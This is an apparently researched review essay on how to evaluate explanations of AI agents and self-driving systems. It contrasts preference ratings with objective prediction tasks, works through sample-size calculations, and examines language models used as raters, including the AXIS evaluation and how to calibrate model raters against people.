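A passenger can read a true explanation and still not know what the car will do next. To test whether an explanation helps, an evaluator gives people a task after they read it, then compares their answers with those of people who read something else or nothing. HEADD's raters gave preferences but did no such task, and the AXIS prediction scores came from a language model, so neither result shows whether the explanations help people.

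### Tasks instead of opinions

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) make the case for such tasks in evaluating explanations of agents that learn by trial and error to collect rewards. They argue that researchers often call an explanation method successful because people rated it highly, without testing it on its intended audience or for its intended purpose. Ratings measure opinions, and may also depend heavily on who answers and how the questions are worded. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure actionability as well, which they define as "the ability of explanations to affect or change human behaviour".

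One example uses a small grid world in which soldiers protect farming villagers from skeletons. A participant studies pictures showing how highly one soldier values each possible action in various situations. The participant then sees a new situation and picks the soldier's next action from a list: north, south, east, west or attack. The right answer is north, because the soldier is going to protect a villager from the threat nearest to her. The evaluator can check this by running the agent, so scoring the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

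The example also shows two weaknesses of predicting a single action. Someone who knows what soldiers are for might guess the answer without the pictures, and one step reveals little about a plan of hundreds of steps.

| Task after reading the explanation | What counts as success | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | The agent does what the person predicted | People may guess it |
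| Pick the agent's goal from a list | The choice matches the goal used in training | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
| Predict the next sub-goal, such as crossing a bridge | The choice matches the researchers' label | Nobody agrees on what a sub-goal is |
| Choose a change to the scene that would alter the action | The agent acts differently after the change | A counterfactual explanation may state the answer |
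| Work with the agent | A higher team score or fewer conflicts | A team may do well without explanations |

Researchers can also ask participants to find a fault, which is the task closest to a developer's job. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), 70 people tried to identify what in an agent's surroundings had led it to act wrongly. Of these, 37, chosen at random, received explanations and the other 33 did not, so comparing the groups can show whether explanations made fault-finding more accurate.

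Tests in which people work with a system need particular care over whose results to keep. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), people used a planning tool to explore possible plans and earned a bonus of up to £5 for the best result they reached. The researchers analysed only the 131 people who had used the explanation interface at least once and had reached a solvable version of the problem. But whether offering explanations helps also depends on the people who ignore them or never reach a solvable version. An evaluator should keep these people in the main analysis and report the active users separately.

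### Feeling sure and being right

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tried goal prediction with the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers trained four agents with different goals: one to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive and one to lose a life quickly. Then 100 people each saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each kind, each time choosing the agent's goal from these four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

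| Explanation | Correct (%) | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar moment from its training | 53.0 | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9 | 3.01 |
| The agent's next action, in words | 28.7 | 3.50 |
| Picture marking what most influenced the action | 22.5 | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the explanation that described the next action in words almost as well as the video, but only the video clearly helped with all four goals. Confidence was also a poor guide to whether an explanation helped. With the next-action explanation, people were "very confident" in 48 answers, but only 20.8% of those were right.

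The explanation that listed expected rewards did well mainly on the agent whose goal was to lose a life, where people were right 50.5% of the time. This was the only agent with negative rewards, so the minus sign revealed its goal. Accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30%.

Guessing habits can also raise a score. With the next-action explanation, people correctly identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time. But they chose "survive" for 144 of their 400 answers, so they would have been right about that agent 36% of the time even if they had ignored the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that answers the same questions without an explanation, partly because its answers show such habits. They add that this group could read a plain description of the next action, which is roughly what the next-action explanation in Ms. Pac-Man provides. The video raised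 accuracy by about 24 percentage points over that explanation.

Researchers still draw conclusions about effectiveness from ratings. *CausalXRL* (2026) concludes that participants found the explanations "highly effective" because their average agreement with statements such as "The explanations helped you understand what the agents were doing" was between 4.38 and 4.63 out of 5. This may accurately describe what participants thought, but the Ms. Pac-Man results show that such ratings can reveal little about what participants learned.

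### A prediction task can mislead too

Predicting what a system will do is different from using it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested how much this difference matters. A simulated AI judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. It explained its answer with either four examples of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

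In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer from its explanation. In another, 102 people made their own judgements about the meals. Of these, 65 received the AI's advice with both kinds of explanation, 19 received advice alone and 18 had no help.

| | Examples (%) | Ingredients (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct | 64 | 64 |
| Predicting the AI: preferred this explanation | 62 | 38 |
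| Judging the meals: preferred this explanation | 37 | 63 |
| Judging the meals: correct when the AI was wrong | 63 | 48 |

The preference reversed when the task changed. People who judged the meals preferred the ingredient lists, although these left them worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. Prediction accuracy did not reveal this problem because it was the same for both kinds of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

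The researchers suspect the difference comes from effort. Someone who has to predict the AI's answer must study the explanation, while someone judging a meal can skip it and accept the advice. In a small follow-up, 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the examples, as people had in the prediction experiment. Thinking aloud probably made them pay more attention to the explanations.

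Overall, people who judged meals with explained advice were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% with advice alone and 46% without help. But the AI was right in 75% of cases, so a person who accepted every recommendation would have been right about as often. The explanations were useful only to the extent that they helped people reject bad advice, which an evaluator can't measure by testing only cases where the agent acts correctly.

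This weakens the case for testing next-action prediction when an explanation is meant for passengers. A developer looking for faults needs to predict what an agent will do, but a passenger more often has to decide whether to worry, ask for help or go back to reading, and may not listen to the explanation at all. A prediction test still shows whether passengers could learn something from the explanation if they paid attention, but it doesn't show whether they would pay attention.

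### Questions about a team's plan

A useful explanation of several agents' behaviour often has to cover which agent will do what, and in what order. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) deals with teams in which each agent follows its own learned rules and sees only its immediate surroundings. No agent has the whole plan, and the order of the tasks can vary from run to run.

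For each run, the method records the order of the tasks, leaving it open where the agents' separate records don't determine it. It then answers questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it, and what happens next. For example, it might answer that two robots can complete task C only after task A, and that task B "may" also have to come first.

Boggess and colleagues tested the method on four simulated domains: search and rescue, food collection, a warehouse, and rooms whose doors open when an agent stands on a plate. The settings had up to nine agents and 19 tasks. These tests measured the size of the output and how long it took to produce. In the largest search and rescue setting, a summary of one run had eight nodes, while the baseline's diagrams had 534.

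No method existed for decentralised teams, so Boggess and colleagues adapted older single-agent methods as a baseline. The baseline handled each agent separately, then placed the summaries side by side or merged the explanations. They compared it with their new method in two studies with people recruited through university mailing lists. Every participant used both methods, and a random half began with the new one.

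| | Study of summaries | Study of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 21 |
| Questions with each method | 6 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 4.25 correct with the new method, 3.10 with the baseline | Higher with the new method for when, why-not and what questions |
| Ratings that rose significantly | Completeness only | All seven |

In the study of explanations, accuracy rose, as did the seven ratings of understanding, satisfaction, detail, completeness, actionability, reliability and trust. People took no longer to answer, even though the new explanations included uncertain conditions.

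In the study of summaries, accuracy rose by almost a fifth of the scale, but the ratings hardly moved. Even the rise in completeness ($p \leq 0.04$) is weak evidence, because seven ratings were tested. Before asking for ratings, Boggess and colleagues told these participants how many answers they had got right, which should have brought the ratings closer to the accuracy scores. People may have liked the baseline's familiar flowchart layout, as Boggess and colleagues suggest.

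Each person in the study of explanations answered only two questions of each type with each method, yet the test statistics imply that for every type, at least 18 of the 21 people scored higher with the new explanations. (This follows from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how many people can fall far below the average.) One possible reason for such a uniform improvement is that only the new explanations contained the answers.

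The sample "what" question supports this suspicion. The explanation lists two tasks that robots will complete after robot 2 checks the stairs, and one, fighting a fire, that they may complete. The participant has to select every task that could follow, "based on the explanation". This takes careful reading but no understanding of the team. The baseline explanation doesn't list uncertain tasks, so its readers had no way to know about the fire. Leaving out a possible task is a fault in an explanation, but the evaluator could have found it without recruiting participants.

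The "why not" questions were a better test because people had to apply the explanation to a situation it didn't describe. They saw a map on which a robot had failed, read an explanation of why it failed, and predicted whether a robot would succeed on a different map.

### More confident without an explanation

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, compared explanations with no explanation. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program built around its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has committed to. Its designers write these explicitly into the program, so a method can extract the actual reasons for an action from it.

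Those reasons can make a long list. A full explanation of why a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula was that the first side was ready, the robot wanted to cook pancakes, it wanted to make pancakes, and it had a spatula. A contrastive explanation, which covers only why the agent did one thing instead of another, was "I did this because I have a spatula."

Winikoff randomly assigned people to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Everyone read about three situations with the pancake robot and three with a search and rescue drone. Of 161 responses, 104 remained after exclusions, or about 35 per group.

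People who read contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who read full ones, with median ratings of 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. They believed they understood the system better in only one of the six situations, and were more confident that it had acted correctly in two. When Winikoff showed everyone both kinds, they preferred the contrastive explanations in two situations and the full ones in two others.

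In two situations, people given no explanation were more confident that the system had done the right thing than people given full explanations ($p = 0.010$ and $0.012$). One was the spatula situation, and in the other the drone headed for a charging station because its battery was low. Both actions look sensible without any explanation. Winikoff speculates that a long or complicated explanation can lower confidence, perhaps because readers start looking for a problem where they had seen none.

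Median trust was somewhat higher with no explanation than with a full one, but the difference was not statistically significant. His results therefore don't support his further conclusion that full explanations reduced trust.

Winikoff measured trust with a single question and a longer questionnaire, and removed 27 people whose two scores differed by two points or more out of ten, about a fifth of those who had passed the attention checks. Removing people because of their answers to the outcome questions can undo the benefit of random assignment, particularly if one kind of explanation makes people's trust less steady. The analysis should at least appear with and without them.

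All the outcomes are reports of what people felt. Nobody had to predict the drone's next move, so the results don't show which group understood the drone best. This is more worrying because the full explanation seems to contain a mistake in two situations, where it mentions "a task to guide the first responder" although the drone had agreed to deliver supplies. The groups' confidence did not differ significantly in either situation.

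### When explanations expose a car's mistakes

Passengers' feelings matter in their own right, since few people would choose a car that frightens them. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured these feelings in a virtual-reality driving simulator in *A transparency paradox?* (2025). Thirty-nine passengers each took three rides of about four minutes, in random order, while the car announced what it saw and why it acted.

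On one ride the announcements were vague, calling both cars and bicycles "vehicles" and traffic lights "traffic signs". On the other two they were detailed, but some were wrong, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. The errors never affected the driving. During each ride, passengers pressed a button whenever the car's decision or explanation made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. After each ride, they rated their feelings on scales from 1 to 7.

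| Announcements | Felt safe | Anxious | Felt like taking over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.26 |
| Detailed, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.64 |
| Detailed, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.90 |

Frequent errors made passengers more anxious and more likely to press the button than on either of the other rides. Passengers also felt less safe with frequent errors than when only one announcement was wrong. Their wish to take over differed significantly only between the vague ride and the one with many errors. With few errors, detailed announcements did not make passengers feel clearly safer or less safe than vague ones.

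Omeiza and colleagues also measured how far each passenger's gaze strayed from that of a researcher who knew all the routes. These results are hard to use because they report in their discussion that gaze strayed most on the ride with many errors, but their table shows that it strayed least there. Neither gaze measure correlated with anxiety.

Vague announcements can reassure passengers by hiding the car's errors, so the table is a poor reason to use them when the car makes many mistakes. One passenger felt less anxious with vague announcements because "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings", but the wording had been chosen to hide errors. Omeiza and colleagues acknowledge that confusing a bicycle with a motorcycle could matter in more complicated traffic, so passengers who became anxious may have had good reason to. Feeling safe is a benefit only if the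 car is safe, and the car never drove badly in the study.

Every ride had announcements, so the results can't show whether any of them were better than silence. A follow-up study could add a silent ride and pause each ride once or twice to ask passengers what the car would do next. This would show whether the detailed announcements also taught them something.

### A test for the lane-change scene

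An evaluator who wants to know whether an explanation of the blue car's lane change helps people could run the following test.

Everyone watches the original clip, with the blue car's destination marked. One group then reads the explanation, for example: "The blue car moved left because the car ahead was slowing down to turn right and would have delayed it." The no-explanation group reads a description of about the same length: "The blue car was in the right lane behind another car, then moved into the left lane and drove on past it."

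Both groups then watch a new clip. The other car cuts in and slows down as before, but the marker shows that the blue car's destination is now on the side road to the right. The clip stops before the blue car reacts, and the question is "What will the blue car do next?"

- A. Move to the left lane and drive straight on past the junction.
- B. Move to the left lane, pass the other car and stop beside the junction.
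- C. Slow down behind the other car and turn right after it.
- D. Stay in the right lane and drive straight on past the junction.

The expected answer is C, because overtaking would make the blue car miss its turn. The evaluator should confirm this by running the planner on the new scene, say 100 times, and use the scene only if the planner almost always does the same thing. Each participant should see the options in a random order.

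The question separates people who understand the reason from those who have only noticed a pattern. Someone who has concluded that the blue car always overtakes a braking car will choose A. Someone who read that the car moved left to avoid a collision might also choose A. Another group could read that collision explanation, and if they did worse than the no-explanation group, the explanation would be misleading them.

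Using a new clip is also the main guard against explanations that state the answer, because copying "moved left" leads to a wrong choice. Some explanations could still reveal the answer, such as "If it had been turning right too, it would have waited behind the other car." To catch these, the evaluator shows the explanation, the question and the options to a few dozen other people who see neither clip. They don't know the new destination, so they can't work out that the answer is C. If they choose C much more often than people who see only the question and options, the wording reveals the answer. The evaluator should then change the test scene, not the explanation, since editing the explanation would mean testing a different one.

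Suppose that 55% of the no-explanation group would answer correctly. That is far above the 25% expected from guessing, but people know a lot about driving. Suppose also that the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 70%, which would mean that the explanation corrects a third of the people who would otherwise be wrong. With $p_1 = 0.55$ and $p_2 = 0.70$, the number of people needed in each group is

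$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.2475 + 0.21)}{0.0225} \approx 160.$$

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level for a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. A slightly more careful calculation, which pools the two groups when testing for a difference, gives 163 per group, or 326 people in total. If one person in ten fails the attention checks, the evaluator has to recruit about 364.

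With only 20 people per group, the test would detect the same rise about one time in six. Comparing two explanations usually takes far more people than comparing one explanation with none, because the difference is likely to be smaller. Detecting a rise from 65% to 70% would take nearly 1,400 people per group.

One question about one scene shows only that the explanation helps with that question. If each person instead answers one question about each of four scenes, the evaluator learns more from fewer people. If one person's answers correlate at 0.2, each group needs about

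$$\frac{163 \times (1 + 3 \times 0.2)}{4} \approx 66$$

people. At least one of the four scenes should be one in which the planner makes a mistake, such as wrongly expecting a stopped car to turn. The evaluator can then also ask whether people would want the car to carry on, which is closer to a decision that a passenger might have to make.

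## Using a language model as the rater

Asking people a single question about one explanation of the lane change can take more than 300 participants. A language model can answer the same question, or rate the same explanation, in seconds, and another team can rerun the test later with the same prompt and settings. Using a model can also save a lot of money. Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Arena*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate explanations of machine-learning predictions 17,252 times, each time on eight criteria. They also paid people £6.50 each to rate six explanations. At that rate, the same number of human ratings would have cost about £18,700.

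### How AXIS produces and scores an explanation

Every numerical score in the AXIS evaluation came from a language model. Gyevnár and colleagues used Claude 3.5 as the rater because it had not written any of the explanations. They argue that a model can substitute for users here because driving is a familiar subject that probably appears often in its training data.

AXIS gives the explaining model a text record of the scene, including the vehicles' positions, speeds and manoeuvres. In each round, the model sends the simulator one query, reads the result and writes an explanation. For the lane change, it could remove the other car. If the blue car then doesn't change lanes, the other car was probably a cause. The model could also make the blue car stay in its lane from a given moment, add a vehicle, or look up what a vehicle was doing at a given time. It can stop when it needs no more information,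 and must stop after ten rounds. It then writes a final explanation from everything it has collected.

The evaluation used ten scenes with up to five vehicles. Five scenes show normal driving, two include a driver who behaves irrationally, and three contain hidden vehicles. The appendix lists one to three questions for each scene, 22 in total. Five models answered them with AXIS and, as a baseline, from the text record alone. Claude then gave four scores.

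- Preference combines four items from the satisfaction scale (detail, satisfaction, completeness and trust), each rated from 1 to 5. The score is their geometric mean, $(d \cdot s \cdot c \cdot t)^{1/4}$.
- Correctness, also from 1 to 5, is how well the explanation matches the expert reference.
- Goal prediction is how often Claude picks the vehicle's goal from four options after reading the scene and the explanation.
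- Action prediction is the same test for the vehicle's next manoeuvre.

A single low mark lowers a geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. Marks of 4, 4, 4 and 1 have a geometric mean of 2.83 and an ordinary average of 3.25. AXIS preference scores are geometric means, so they can't be compared directly with HEADD's quality scores, which are ordinary averages and leave out trust.

### What the scores show

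Each cell below gives the baseline score followed by the AXIS score. The prediction results are converted from percentages to numbers of correct answers.

| Explaining model | Preference | Correctness | Goals right (of 22) | Actions right (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 13 → 16 | 13 → 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 11 → 16 | 13 → 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.81 → 2.36 | 3.14 → 3.59 | 10 → 14 | 6 → 14 |
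| o4-mini | 3.19 → 3.15 | 3.59 → 4.23 | 12 → 15 | 13 → 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 11 → 11 | 13 → 11 |

Correctness rose for all five models, while preference fell for three of them, though only slightly for o4-mini. (The paper's text lists OpenAI's o1 where its tables have o4-mini.)

The individual gains are uncertain. For o4-mini, correctness rose by 0.64, with a standard error of about 0.41 if we treat the two sets of scores as independent. The consistency across models is better evidence, although all five models answered the same questions and the same rater scored them.

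Gyevnár and colleagues report that goal prediction improved by at least 23% for four models. This is a relative figure, and for GPT-4.1 it means 16 correct answers instead of 13. The 22 questions come from only ten scenes, and a vehicle's goal is the same for every question about it, so a single scene with three questions could produce a gain of this size.

Claude also made the predictions without reading any explanation, and got 56% of the goals and 53% of the actions right. Averaged over the five models, it got 52% and 53% right with baseline explanations, so they didn't help. With AXIS explanations, it got 65% and 57% right. These probably helped Claude identify goals, but there is little sign that they helped it predict the next action.

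AXIS may improve goal prediction simply because its simulations reveal the vehicle's destination. It runs each simulation to the end, often with the vehicle at its destination, and the explaining model receives the resulting positions. The baseline model has to infer the destination. Giving both models the destination would show whether the simulated alternatives help in any other way.

Average scores can also be high for poor explanations. In the peer-reviewed version of May 2026, Gyevnár and colleagues read the explanations and found that models mostly ignored irrational driving, which left their explanations of those scenes incomplete. Yet in the scene where another car weaves between lanes, the correctness scores Claude gave AXIS averaged about 4.2 across the five models, among the highest for any scene. The expert reference for that scene mentions efficiency first and the weaving second,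 so an explanation could match much of it without mentioning the weaving.

The same version classifies preference, correctness and prediction as measures that require a user study, but it reports the same scores from Claude and leaves a study with people to future work.

### The best of several attempts

Gyevnár and colleagues had Claude score the explanation from every AXIS round, and the table gives the scores from the round with the highest combined preference and correctness. The baseline had only one attempt.

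Choosing explanations by noisy scores inflates the scores of the chosen ones here, as it does when a team selects human explanations. If a model writes five equally good explanations whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest will be about 0.6 points above the average score.

The appendix also gives each scene's average over all rounds. Weighting these averages by the number of questions in each scene gives approximate correctness scores without selection.

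| Explaining model | Baseline | AXIS, all rounds | AXIS, best round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.22 | 3.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 | 3.17 | 3.59 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 | 3.85 | 4.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 | 3.66 | 4.00 |

The average gain over the baseline falls from 0.43 to 0.22. The gain nearly disappears for Llama and becomes a small loss for DeepSeek-R1. Llama rarely stopped before the tenth round, while the other models usually did, so Llama had the most attempts to choose from.

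The average over all rounds is somewhat unfair to AXIS because it includes explanations that a model wrote after only one or two queries. The goal prediction result is more robust, since goal prediction played no part in the selection and its average over all rounds is still about 64%.

DeepSeek-V3's selected explanations score lower on correctness than its average over all rounds. GPT-4.1's selected explanations have a preference score of 2.50, compared with about 2.71 over all rounds. These results are surprising if the best explanation was really chosen for each question, although part of the difference may arise because questions with more rounds count for more in the all-round figures. Anyone who builds on these results should recompute them from the published data.

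The selection also used information that wouldn't be available in a real car, since correctness depends on an expert's account of the scene. A fairer comparison would score the final explanation, the one AXIS gives the user, or give the baseline as many attempts as AXIS.

### Marked down for missing numbers

Gyevnár and colleagues read Claude's reasons for its scores to find out why preference fell. Claude often scored explanations low because they left out raw data such as exact timings and distances, which people may consider superfluous.

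The prompts help explain this complaint. Claude received the scene as lists of coordinates and speeds, whereas HEADD's raters watched a clip, so an explanation without numbers could look incomplete to Claude. AXIS also told the explaining models not to include raw arrays of states or actions, so Claude was marking them down partly for following instructions.

However, the baseline explanations were probably written under the same instruction, so the missing numbers better explain why preference scores were low in general than why AXIS sometimes scored below the baseline. Only human ratings of the same explanations could show whether people would also have preferred the baseline.

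### How closely models agree with people

The AXIS paper cites work by De Bona and colleagues as evidence that models can replace crowdsourced raters, but calls the results preliminary. Later studies have found anything from fairly strong agreement between models and human raters to almost none.

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from 14 models with ratings from 216 people. They rated explanations of film recommendations, which one model had written from 18 prompts, on qualities such as satisfaction, transparency and persuasiveness. The models' rankings correlated moderately with people's, but their scores agreed poorly, and agreement depended on the model's size and the quality being judged.

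A model might therefore be good enough to choose which of 18 versions to test on people. But if people rate the human explanations and a model rates the machine's, comparing the averages would be a mistake, because a difference of 0.4 points could come entirely from how each rater uses the scale.

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues found a higher rank correlation, 0.693, between GPT-5.4's ratings and those of 48 people. But the people rated six explanations of a single prediction, whether a telephone customer would cancel, so the result may not hold for other cases.

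In an earlier study, *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used questions closer to HEADD's. They asked people, GPT-4o and a small Mistral model whether explanations of a flower classifier were satisfying, complete, useful and trustworthy. They concluded that the models could assess explanations effectively on such subjective questions but were not yet good enough to replace human raters. Both models are now old, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

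Some studies are too small to show how well model raters agree with people. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), none of the correlations between model raters and a user study was statistically significant, although the highest were about 0.5. The reported $p$-values imply only 12 data points, and with so few, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.83. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found only fair agreement between models and a legal expert, but its 30 documents were also too few for a reliable estimate.

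Agreement among models is a poor substitute for agreement with people. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, two models' trustworthiness scores correlated at 0.86, while a third model's scores had almost no correlation with either. An evaluator using only the first two would have seen strong agreement. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), models judged 24 explanations of software failures and were almost unanimous on whether the explanations gave causes and suggested actions. They also agreed well with 12 people on those criteria, but less well on brevity, on which the people were never unanimous.

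Using a model as the rater doesn't solve the problem of checking truth either. GPT-5.4 rated how faithfully each explanation reflected the reasoning of the system it explained. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared these ratings with a test that removes the supposedly most important inputs first and measures how much the system's output changes. The output should change a lot if the explanation is faithful. The correlation was −0.127, so the ratings were almost unrelated to how explanations did on this test. Wardatzky and colleagues found that neither people nor models reliably noticed false content.

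AXIS avoids part of this problem by giving Claude the expert reference, but an error in the reference can then affect the score. Claude judged two of the 22 answers against the reference that gives the wrong direction for the vehicle's lane change. Three of the five baseline models received a 5 for one of these answers and a 1 for the other. The error may be the reason, and someone should read the answers behind a split like this before using the scores.

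### Length and a model's own text

HEADD's raters preferred longer explanations, so a model that does the same isn't necessarily biased. A test for length bias should check whether the model rewards length more than people do.

Longer explanations may also make the rater worse at prediction tasks. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini received the highest correctness scores in the AXIS study, but their explanations did not help Claude predict the next action. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the extra context and causes seemed to "confuse" the rater. An evaluator could test this by shortening the explanations and repeating the task.

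Other research cited by Wardatzky and colleagues found that model raters favour text from their own model family and answers that appear later in a list. Using Claude to rate other companies' models was a sensible precaution against the first bias. It may not be enough when model text is compared with human writing, because chatbots from different companies can have similar styles, and a rater might prefer that style to a passenger's blunt sentence. The film study can't show whether this happens, because one model wrote all the explanations.

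The wording of the rater's instructions also affects its ratings. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to answer as a developer, data scientist, manager or non-technical user. The assigned role accounted for about 71% of the variation in its ratings of simplicity, and the non-technical user generally gave the lowest scores. An evaluator who tried several roles and kept the one that favoured a new method would bias the evaluation.

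### Calibrating a model rater

Calibration means comparing the model's ratings with human ratings on a sample before relying on the model to rate the rest. The procedure below is for explanations of driving scenes, but little of it is specific to driving.

The language model should rate a sample of explanations that people have also scored. HEADD is a natural starting point, but it contains no machine-written explanations, and its published scores may be in newer models' training data. The evaluator should therefore add new human ratings of both human and machine explanations. The model should get the same questions as the people and, if possible, the same clip.

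The sample has to be large enough to estimate the correlation precisely. A measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.73 with 30 explanations and 0.39 to 0.60 with 200. The evaluator should also compute the correlation separately for each question. GPT-5.4's average scores ranged from 2.89 for helping someone act to 5.70 for clarity, on a scale from 1 to 7. If people's average scores differ in a similar way, pooling the questions will produce a high correlation even when the model's scores don't distinguish clear explanations from unclear ones.

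**A model's agreement with people is best compared with people's agreement with each other.** *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 models as judges, and 36 of them had a correlation of at least 0.80 with people's scores. A high correlation can hide a consistent error, since a model that always scores one point too high has a perfect correlation. So the study also compared each model's Cohen's kappa with the average kappa between people, which was 0.801.

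For ratings as noisy as those of driving explanations, a simple comparison is to leave out one person at a time. The evaluator correlates that person's scores with the average of the others, then does the same for the model. If a single rating has reliability $\rho$ and the average of the other raters has reliability $R$, a typical person's correlation with that average is

$$r_{\text{person}} = \sqrt{\rho R}.$$

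With $\rho = 0.25$ and four other raters, $R$ is 0.57 and a typical person's ratings correlate with the average of the other four at 0.38. A model with a correlation of 0.50 would therefore predict that average better than a typical person does. Dividing 0.50 by $\sqrt{R}$ to correct for noise in the average gives 0.66, so the model is about as informative as the average of two or three people.

This doesn't mean that five runs of the model can replace a dozen people. Different people's errors partly cancel out, but a model that rates explanations without timings too low will do so in every run.

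A model can't be shown to answer a question well if people disagree with one another on it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.48 between people and models on one criterion, and agreement between people was also comparatively low. The researchers kept this criterion for qualitative analysis but not as an official measure.

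To test whether length or style biases the model's ratings, the evaluator subtracts the average human rating from the model's rating for each explanation and checks whether the difference grows with the number of words. Padding a few explanations with sentences that add no information is a more direct test, provided that people rate the padded versions too.

The same subtraction can reveal a preference for machine-written text. If $M$ is the model's average rating and $H$ is people's, the bias is

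$$B = (M_{\text{machine}} - H_{\text{machine}}) - (M_{\text{human}} - H_{\text{human}}).$$

Suppose the model rates machine explanations 4.2 and human explanations 3.5, while people rate them 3.6 and 3.4. Machine explanations lead by 0.7 in the model's ratings but by only 0.2 in people's, so $B$ is 0.5. The evaluator can check whether the rater favours its own model family by making the same calculation with explanations from that family and from another.

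Human ratings of a random sample can correct the model's average. Suppose a model gives 1,000 machine-generated explanations an average rating of 3.9. On a random 200 of them, the model's average is 3.8 and the human average is 3.4. The model's ratings are 0.4 points too high on the sample, so the corrected average for all 1,000 is 3.5. The report should include all four averages, how closely people agreed with each other and with the model, and the exact model version and prompt.

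This correction isn't always worthwhile. If model and human scores have the same spread and correlate at less than 0.5, the corrected average is noisier than the average of the 200 human scores alone. Several of the correlations above are near that threshold, so for some questions the evaluator would do better to ignore the model's scores.

Prediction scores need their own calibration against people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) used algorithms in place of people on prediction tasks, then checked in user studies whether the explanations that helped the algorithms also helped people. For AXIS, people could answer the goal question with and without an explanation in each of the ten scenes. If the explanations that help Claude don't help these people, Claude's prediction scores can't be used to estimate what passengers would learn.
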